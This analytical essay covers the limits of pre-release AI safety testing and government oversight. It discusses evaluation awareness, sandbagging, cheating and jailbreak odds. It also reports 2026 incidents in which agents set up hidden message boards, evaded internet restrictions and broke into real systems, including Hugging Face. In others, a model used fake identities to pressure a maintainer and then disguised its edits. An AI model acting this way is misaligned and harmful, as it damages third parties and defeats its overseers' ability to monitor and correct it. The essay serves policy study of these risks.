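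The result of a test also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts at a task will probably fail if the tester tries once. It has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰), and a 97% chance in fifty. A patient attacker can often make fifty attempts, as long as the failures don't reveal the attack.

Cheating causes the opposite error. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer in an off-limits file gets full marks for an attack it may be unable to carry out. If testers throw out that attempt, they still don't know whether the model could have succeeded without cheating, so they have to run the task again with the loophole closed.

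### Tests that a model recognizes

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A model can recognize a test without sandbagging, and there is much more evidence of evaluation awareness than of sandbagging.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no sign of awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional.

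It is hard to predict how a model's awareness of being tested will change its behavior. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved at similar points in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what would be expected if they had been trying to look good for the examiners.

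Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also widest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, a model that thinks the test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

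A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in about a third of attempts, but in fewer than a tenth when a line in the instructions mentioned a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed. The work took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two results may be compatible, because the line also hinted at the benchmark's purpose, which Hsu and Arnesen found was the information that mattered.

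This makes good test results hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Training may have made them more honest. But peralice also saw almost no cheating from Fable 5.2 on most of the tests in a set built to catch cheating, and then watched the model exploit flaws in an ordinary programming task. A government that saw only the first set of results would have been too reassured.

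Sandbagging would be worse for a release decision, since it hides the ability itself. In a 2025 UK AISI exercise, one team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on correct answers brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform, so a jump in score did not prove deception. Because the first team had trained the models to sandbag, the exercise does not show how often commercial models do so.

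When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it checked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by having another AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and that it caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

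METR's method is the best available answer to the worry about sandbagging, but it works only while a model's reasoning is readable and gives the tester true information. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than UK AISI anticipated.

### Tests that models outgrow

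A developer can argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous only if there are tasks it fails, and such tasks are running out.

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks and gave the same tasks to the models. They then fitted a curve on which a model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds more than half the time on tasks that take a person ten minutes, and less often on tasks that take a day.

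Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6)) and roughly triple in the six months an agency might need to build a test.

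METR's own tasks also became too easy to measure new models precisely. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). That month's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test was nearly saturated. When a model solves almost everything, the few tasks left provide little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. For many of the longest tasks, the human time was also estimated rather than measured.

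UK AISI's simulated attack on a company, The Last Ones, may also be getting too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it far more often than GPT-5.5 had a few months before. Once models succeed every time, the test will no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

Harder tests are possible, but each costs more than the last. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a human 32 hours. Two people have to attempt each task to measure how long it takes, which requires 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. A million dollars is a tenth of CAISI's annual appropriation, and it would go to one set of tests in one field.

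In the meantime, officials can rely more on the trend in the horizon figures than on the figures themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data to include the uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

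The scale is also uneven for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

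The trend is therefore reliable enough to use for planning, and it is strong evidence that last year's test is too easy. A rule that held back any model with a time horizon above 24 hours would be harder to justify, because nobody can say with much confidence whether a current model is above or below that limit.

### Safeguards that hold until launch

Safeguards have improved, but UK AISI's experts could still bypass them in every system they tested. The time the experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

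Far more people attack a model's safeguards after release than during testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working jailbreak takes an average of 2,000 hours of skilled effort to find, and that each hour has the same chance of success. A team that spends 400 hours has an 18% chance of finding one (1 − e^(−400/2,000)), so the safeguards will probably pass. After release, 5,000 people try for two hours each. If each of their hours is only a fifth as productive as an expert's, they contribute the equivalent of 2,000 expert hours, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds a jailbreak, which that person could then post online for others to use.

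Fable 5 roughly followed this pattern. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before launch, but someone found a narrower technique within days of the release.

The calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because real attackers lack the testers' inside information and the company monitors them and may ban them before they finish. It also understates the risk, because testers tend to think alike, and an outsider may try something that none of them would have tried however long they worked. Testers can't honestly certify that safeguards will hold, but they can estimate how much work it takes to break them, and a developer can combine that estimate with how quickly it would notice and repair a break.

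### Rare failures and small samples

The earlier calculation, in which 3,000 clean requests still left room for a failure rate of one in 1,000, has a general form. It assumes that each trial is an independent, random draw from the situations the model will meet. A model that fails at a rate *p* passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to bring that probability down to 5%:

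*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If a single failure turns up along the way, the requirement for 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,740 trials.

A computer can ask a model 3,000 short questions and grade the answers, but long agent tasks are impractical to run that many times. UK AISI gave the models ten attempts each at The Last Ones, a test that involves a 32-step attack on a company. If a model failed all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, which is a lot for such a long attack.

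A smaller test can miss problems that a larger one would find. UK AISI staff reviewed 122 cyber runs and found problems in ten. If the institute had carried out only 20 of those runs, picked at random, it would have had about a 15% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To reach 3,000 runs, it would have to review nearly 25 times as many as it did.

The formula also overstates how much most real tests show, because their trials aren't independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and run each 30 times, they have 3,000 trials. But if a failure depends mainly on the scenario, those runs are worth only about 100 independent trials, and testers can rule out only that more than about 3% of scenarios are dangerous.

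### What testers can do about it

The most direct reply is to work harder at elicitation, with more attempts, better scaffolding, and experts who help the model past the steps where it gets stuck. This raises the lower bound, and if testers report the effort behind a score, others can judge how far the bound might still rise. Testers are also beginning to agree on methods. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, though its members still had open questions about how to evaluate agents.

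Fine-tuning goes further, since a model can hardly hide an ability while being trained to use it. UK AISI's exercise supports this, with the caveat about false alarms. But governments mostly can't use this remedy until they get the access needed to fine-tune closed frontier models.

More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognize as tests, but they can also be riskier to run. UK AISI had to pause its riskiest cyber tests after Mythos 5 misused the internet access that was meant to mimic a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work around the end of September: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. These changes were overdue, but they also make the tests less like the open network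 an attacker would use.

An easier approach is to check the tests against what happens after release. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to do this by directly tracking the gap between evaluations and real use. If a test proves too harsh or too lenient for one model, the company can correct it before testing the next. This would help with everyday misconduct, which leaves plenty of data, but not with a catastrophe that has never happened.

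Regulators could instead allow for the errors by acting well before a model reaches the level they fear. Suppose they want to stop any model that could complete half of all 40-hour attacks by itself. The measurement might be off by a factor of 2.3, and better scaffolding after release might double the model's horizon. To allow for both, they would have to act once the measured horizon reached 40 ÷ (2.3 × 2), or about 8.7 hours.

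METR's time horizons mostly measure software work and don't translate directly into attacks. But public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, so a margin that wide would probably catch every new frontier model. The government would then have to block them all or accept a reason for release other than weakness. Developers have already moved to another reason, as when Anthropic released Fable 5 because it trusted the safeguards, not because the model was weak.

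### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

When the tester has to find the danger, a dangerous model passes whenever the search fails. A safety case instead requires the developer to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The tester then looks for flaws in that argument. Britain has long required operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to write safety cases.

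For a frontier model, the top claim might be that a release would give criminals little more help with hacking than they can already get. The developer could support it in one of two ways:

- The model can't do the dangerous thing. This needs tests hard enough for the model to fail, strong elicitation, results from a fine-tuned version, and some evidence against sandbagging.
- The model can do it, but the safeguards will prevent most of the harm. This needs the number of expert hours it took to break them, the time the company takes to notice and fix a break, and an estimate of what an attacker could do in between.

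OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without UK AISI's confirmation that the final safeguards worked. If OpenAI had been required to make a safety case, it would have had to supply that evidence or explain why it didn't matter.

Developers can fairly object that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe. The standard should therefore be lower than proof. With the invented figures used earlier (100 units of harm from a dangerous model, 5 for holding a model back), release is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is below 5%, so a developer would have to make the case that the chance is below that level.

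A more serious weakness of safety cases is that the developer chooses the evidence and writes the argument. Companies can hire skilled persuasive writers, and a regulator without its own experts may be unable to tell whether a well-written case is sound. A safety case changes who has to explain gaps in the evidence, but someone still has to run the tests.

### What a clean result can support

A careful tester can report that a particular version of a model, with particular tools and a stated amount of effort, did not do the dangerous thing. With enough random trials, the tester can also put an upper limit on how often the model would do it in similar conditions. Neither finding holds if a user is more skilled, the scaffold is better or the model recognized that it was being tested.

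How much a clean result should reassure the government depends on how good the test is and how likely danger seemed beforehand. In the earlier example, the test caught 80% of dangerous models, and it passed eight dangerous models and 864 safe ones. A clean result from that test cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 4% to 0.9%. If the test catches only 20% of dangerous models because of poor elicitation or an outdated task, the chance falls only to 3.6%, so the government learns almost nothing from a clean result.

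Now suppose the model is much stronger than its predecessors and experts put the chance of danger at 30%. A clean result from the better test lowers that to 8.7%, which is still above the 5% at which release becomes worthwhile. So although a clean result would be enough to justify releasing a routine update, the developer of a big advance would need further evidence, most likely that its safeguards can withstand a long attack and that it can repair them quickly.

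## What does a test before release leave out?

An accurate test before release can still miss a danger. The harm may happen while the model is inside the company, after customers have changed it, or in a field the testers never examined.

### Harm inside the company

In January 2025, METR argued that AI models can be dangerous inside a company before their release. Governments make researchers who handle dangerous pathogens take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results, and METR wanted the same for AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced bioweapons. It warned that AI agents might pursue goals nobody had given them, even during training. It also objected to secrecy, arguing that a company that announces a model only on release has already exposed the public to a risk that people didn't know about and hadn't accepted.

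In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents had attacked real systems or people during training or testing. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The trouble began in May, when OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they turned the store into a message board. On May 12, an agent left a note there asking the others for a missing file. Two weeks later, another agent got Artifactory to send requests to the internet for it, and the agents began sharing methods like this on the board.

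One OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and restarted its cyber evaluations. By July 8, the agents had a new board, with messages hidden in folder names.

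The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online, combined them with previously unknown software flaws, and ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Three days later, OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems and then linked it to the attack.

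In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The prototype led the attack. Sol, which had been on general release since July 9, played a smaller part, reproducing one exploit and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

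A test before release could not have stopped the prototype, because OpenAI was never going to release it. Sol had already been through such tests. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. A tester who examined only the public version could therefore have truthfully reported that it rarely did this, even though the version in the laboratory would still have been dangerous.

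Release tests might have helped indirectly. UK AISI's tests showed that Sol could complete a long simulated attack on a company network, and such a result could prompt a developer to lock down every internal model of similar strength. But OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with the government only around the end of May, after the agents had started their message board.

### When the test does the damage

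OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Claude's prompts said it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps run Anthropic's tests.

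In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognized in each of these runs that the system was real, but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

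In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

The Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the research model as not intended for general release. Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April but does not say whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had already been released when they carried out their attacks. If they had not, a test at release would have come too late for the victims, and if they had, they had already passed whatever tests Anthropic required.

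A release test could also easily have missed the behavior. A random sample of 3,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six that showed it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked these attacks, so the danger came from running the models without those safeguards on a network that was not sealed.

UK AISI also failed to contain a test in late July, when it deliberately gave agents open internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change to a real software project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. UK AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it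 did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Center, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that these incidents had different causes, but in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. This understates OpenAI's failure, because a monitoring tool raised an alert in June and staff let the evaluation continue.

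Models have also failed during internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model before or without public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company put into limited internal use. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. One could argue that the attacks described above call for better laboratories and not for more government oversight, since they all took place during training or testing, but that argument is harder to apply to a failure in internal use.

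Developers may also learn what a model has done only after releasing it. On June 26, the day GPT-5.6 went to its first customers, a model from the same family was being tested and paid from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). By then the public had been using GPT-5.6 for about two months. Government reviewers could not have considered the incident earlier, because OpenAI itself had not noticed it.

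METR has tried a form of oversight that is not tied to a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and explained how they used and monitored the models. METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

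The assessment ended in mid-March, eight weeks before the first note on OpenAI's message board, so METR had identified roughly the right danger in advance, but it had no power to make anyone act on the warning. Participation was voluntary, and any company could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its private information.

### Changes after release

CAISI has set out some limits of testing before release. In 2025 it held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and it reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reported that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model may also respond differently to the same input. Problems found after release include false claims, security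 exploits and sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures will appear only once people use a model in the full range of real situations, however much the company tests it before release.

Some failures exist before release but are too rare for laboratory tests to find. If one request in a million fails, a service handling 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 failures daily, so a company monitoring its traffic might see within a day what its tests had missed.

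Other dangers arise because the system changes after the test, so the result no longer describes what people are using. A customer may connect the model to email, a bank account or a company network, which lets it act on a mistake instead of only giving a bad answer. The developer may update the model or loosen a filter that annoys users. Somebody may fine-tune it on a few harmful examples and undo most of its safety training.

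Publishing a model's weights makes these problems much harder to correct. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could cut off every user because it controlled access to the model. If it had published the weights, copies would have kept running on other people's computers, and no order could have recalled them. Users could have removed the safeguards, and no company could have monitored what they did next. Testing before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, because it is the last chance to prevent the harm. Testers have to consider what users might do to the model after release, as well as how it behaves during the test.

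If the developer keeps the weights, monitoring can catch some of what the tests missed. But Rao and colleagues found that monitoring had no trusted standards. They cited research showing that a developer may not know how people use its model unless the business offering it tracks and shares this information. Privacy rules and promises to corporate customers can prevent that sharing. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and workshop participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

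The CAISI report collects opinions and earlier research, and does not measure how well any monitoring system works. It still gives a good reason not to replace tests before release with monitoring, because monitoring methods are less developed than testing methods.

### Dangers outside the subject

US government tests focus on security. CAISI has teams for cyber, chemistry and biology, while the testing under Trump's order covers only cyber. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official announced the finalized cyber tests in August but did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

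Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, responded to the administration's plans in May 2026 by calling for much broader measures: audits, assessments of the wider effects of AI systems in use, and basic data and privacy protections. It cited public concern about jobs, education and the environment. It also objected to a proposed working group on oversight that reportedly included only government and industry, leaving out independent researchers, labor representatives and the communities that AI systems affect.

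To make its case, the institute quoted a line from CAISI's own work that calls monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice". The line also appears in NIST's announcement of the CAISI report. The report lists six kinds of monitoring, including one that checks whether a system promotes "human flourishing". CAISI's staff have therefore described a much wider range of concerns than the agency tests for before a release.

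The best defense of narrow tests is that the government should test for what only it can judge. Its intelligence agencies know which methods hostile hackers are using, and its weapons scientists know which steps in building a weapon are hardest. Much of this knowledge is secret. A university can check whether a model treats job applicants fairly, but without those secrets, it can't judge whether an answer would really help somebody build a nuclear device.

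This is a strong reason for the government to test for security dangers first, but a weaker reason to test only for those, because some of its security testing needs no secrets. In 2024, for example, CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hacking ability on challenges from public competitions.

Another defense is that other laws already cover the harms that testing leaves out. If an employer uses a model to reject applicants because of their race, discrimination law applies whether or not anyone tested the model. But such laws are mostly enforced after the harm is done, and the victim has to find out that a model was involved. They also leave gaps. A company that replaces its staff with AI agents may break no law, and it may be unclear which law applies when a chatbot gradually isolates a lonely child from other people.

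Laboratory tests would not fill most of these gaps. Nobody can measure what a model will do to employment by testing it for 30 days, and harm to a child may build up over months of conversation. Data & Society is right that a checkpoint before release can't protect people from these harms, but adding them to CAISI's list of tests would achieve little. Addressing them requires rules about how companies use AI and studies of the effects, which is closer to what Data & Society asked for.

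The hardest omission to defend is within security itself. A test of hacking ability can show that a model is able to break into a server, but not whether it will do so without being asked. In the two weeks before the White House finalized its tests, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had done this. Neither defense of narrow testing covers this danger. Checking whether an agent stays within its instructions takes no classified knowledge, and laws against hacking do not require anyone to check an agent's conduct in advance. UK AISI does examine conduct in its tests, so a government body can do it.

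### Testing earlier and testing again

METR wanted developers to test models before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models will be able to do, and avoid building any they can't handle safely. The proposed SAFE AI Act also provides for testing before internal use. Such testing might have caught some of the failures of OpenAI's long-task model before staff relied on it. It would not have prevented the first message board, which agents set up during training.

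Testing therefore has to begin during training, and the sandbox has to be secure before testing starts. OpenAI moved in this direction after the breach. In late August it was still holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it used smaller runs to check its models' behavior and its safeguards.

CAISI, with a few dozen staff at most, could not supervise every training run at five companies. It could more realistically inspect each company every few months, examining its strongest internal models and the controls on them. METR has done this once, in a pilot it designed to be repeated. Such inspections would also cover prototypes that no one plans to release. Between inspections, each developer would have to run the tests itself and keep the results for the government to check.

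After release, a full new test for every small update would waste effort. A developer should repeat a test when a change could alter its result, for example when it:

- retrains the model
- gives it a tool that can act on the outside world
- weakens a filter
- publishes the weights

The new test can usually be limited to whatever the change affects. CAISI did something similar in June, when it tested Fable 5's improved safeguards. New weights need more testing, because retraining can change abilities that nobody meant to change.

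### Reporting and monitoring

Testers could learn what to look for from incident reports. OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and when its moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others to find. Researchers whose work Fortune (2026) describes said the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. They inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode.

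After the researchers published their findings, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to others it had already shared. It also said, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behavior. A clear standard is indeed lacking, but OpenAI could have told the wiki's moderators what was happening to their site without one.

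*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out the choices such a standard involves, including who reports, whether the law requires them to, whether they can stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. Its definition of incidents includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. This matters for AI agents because the early signs at OpenAI did no harm to outsiders. A note asking for a missing file would hardly seem worth reporting unless near misses counted.

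Investigators also need evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers should report and what they should keep in case investigators ask for it. It discusses using an agent's written reasoning and tool use to find the cause of an incident. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its six runs, it could reconstruct them, including the point at which Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real.

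A deadline for reporting would do little by itself. Anthropic acted quickly once it identified its three incidents on July 24, notifying the organizations on July 27 and publishing its account on July 30. But the earliest attack dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Nearly all the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report, and only monitoring could have shortened it.

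OpenAI had software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it already knowing what the attack looked like. The company now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

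Monitoring can also improve the next round of tests. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-task model into new evaluations, and reports that when the model did better on these, it also behaved more safely in real use. A government tester with access to incident reports from several companies could build such tests from all of them, including tests for failures that a particular developer had not yet seen in its own models.

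An alert is useful only if somebody stops the model, and OpenAI's staff did not do that on June 27. Under its new rules for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and can change them.

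## Can the public trust tests it cannot see?

OpenAI published its new rules for handling alerts, but the US government has kept secret the rules under which it tests OpenAI's models. On August 4, 2026, White House staff presented the finished framework for testing models before release to AI companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

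### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to most federal records. It had received nothing by September 1, so it sued. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) requests the text of the framework, the terms on which companies take part, the companies' names, and the criteria for granting access to a model. It does not request the classified benchmark or its threshold. A White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified, but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

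The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios runs, responded in mid-September with 132 pages. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. He learned almost nothing except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

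On October 30 the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement it had struck with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 records, 60 pages in all, that officials found and withheld:

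- the framework itself, seven pages dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from May, with some discussion of legal authority
- 28 messages to AI developers, totaling 46 pages, about which trusted partners could use a model before its release

The government wrote that disclosure of the framework "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". But the exemption it cited covers only properly classified information, and in August an official had called the framework unclassified. Either the official was wrong or somebody classified the document later. The government also cited an exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice, which is an odd exemption to claim for a finished document that officials have reviewed with outside companies. Its remaining ground is a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which would be enough by itself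 to withhold the framework if a judge accepted it. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 6.

The government's list of withheld records includes messages about trusted partners dated from June 25 to September 17, so the government was still involved in deciding who got early access more than two months after GPT-5.6's general release.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its test results. On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

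Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on June 30 to ask that CAISI be free to publish again. His letter praised CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). ABC News reports that Congress was also asking about the missing reports in August, and that CAISI was still not publishing its research in November. The agencies finished the framework at the end of July, so the reason given in June does little to explain why CAISI was still not publishing months later.

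CAISI had no firm duty to publish. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. CAISI published its long reports in 2024 because its officials at the time wanted to, and their successors could end the practice with an instruction.

CAISI may also be growing less independent of the White House. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Unlike a formal transfer, an informal arrangement may leave no written order for Congress to examine.

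### Favors for the companies

Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the case, told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

Nobody has shown that CAISI softened a finding to please a developer. There is more evidence of favoritism in who gets information and early access. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. A small company that hasn't seen the rules can't prepare for them the way OpenAI can.

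The government's defense in the lawsuit adds to this concern. The government said it withheld the messages about trusted partners because the partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This suggests that a hospital or water company has a better chance of early access if it is already a customer of a large AI developer, whether or not it needs protection most.

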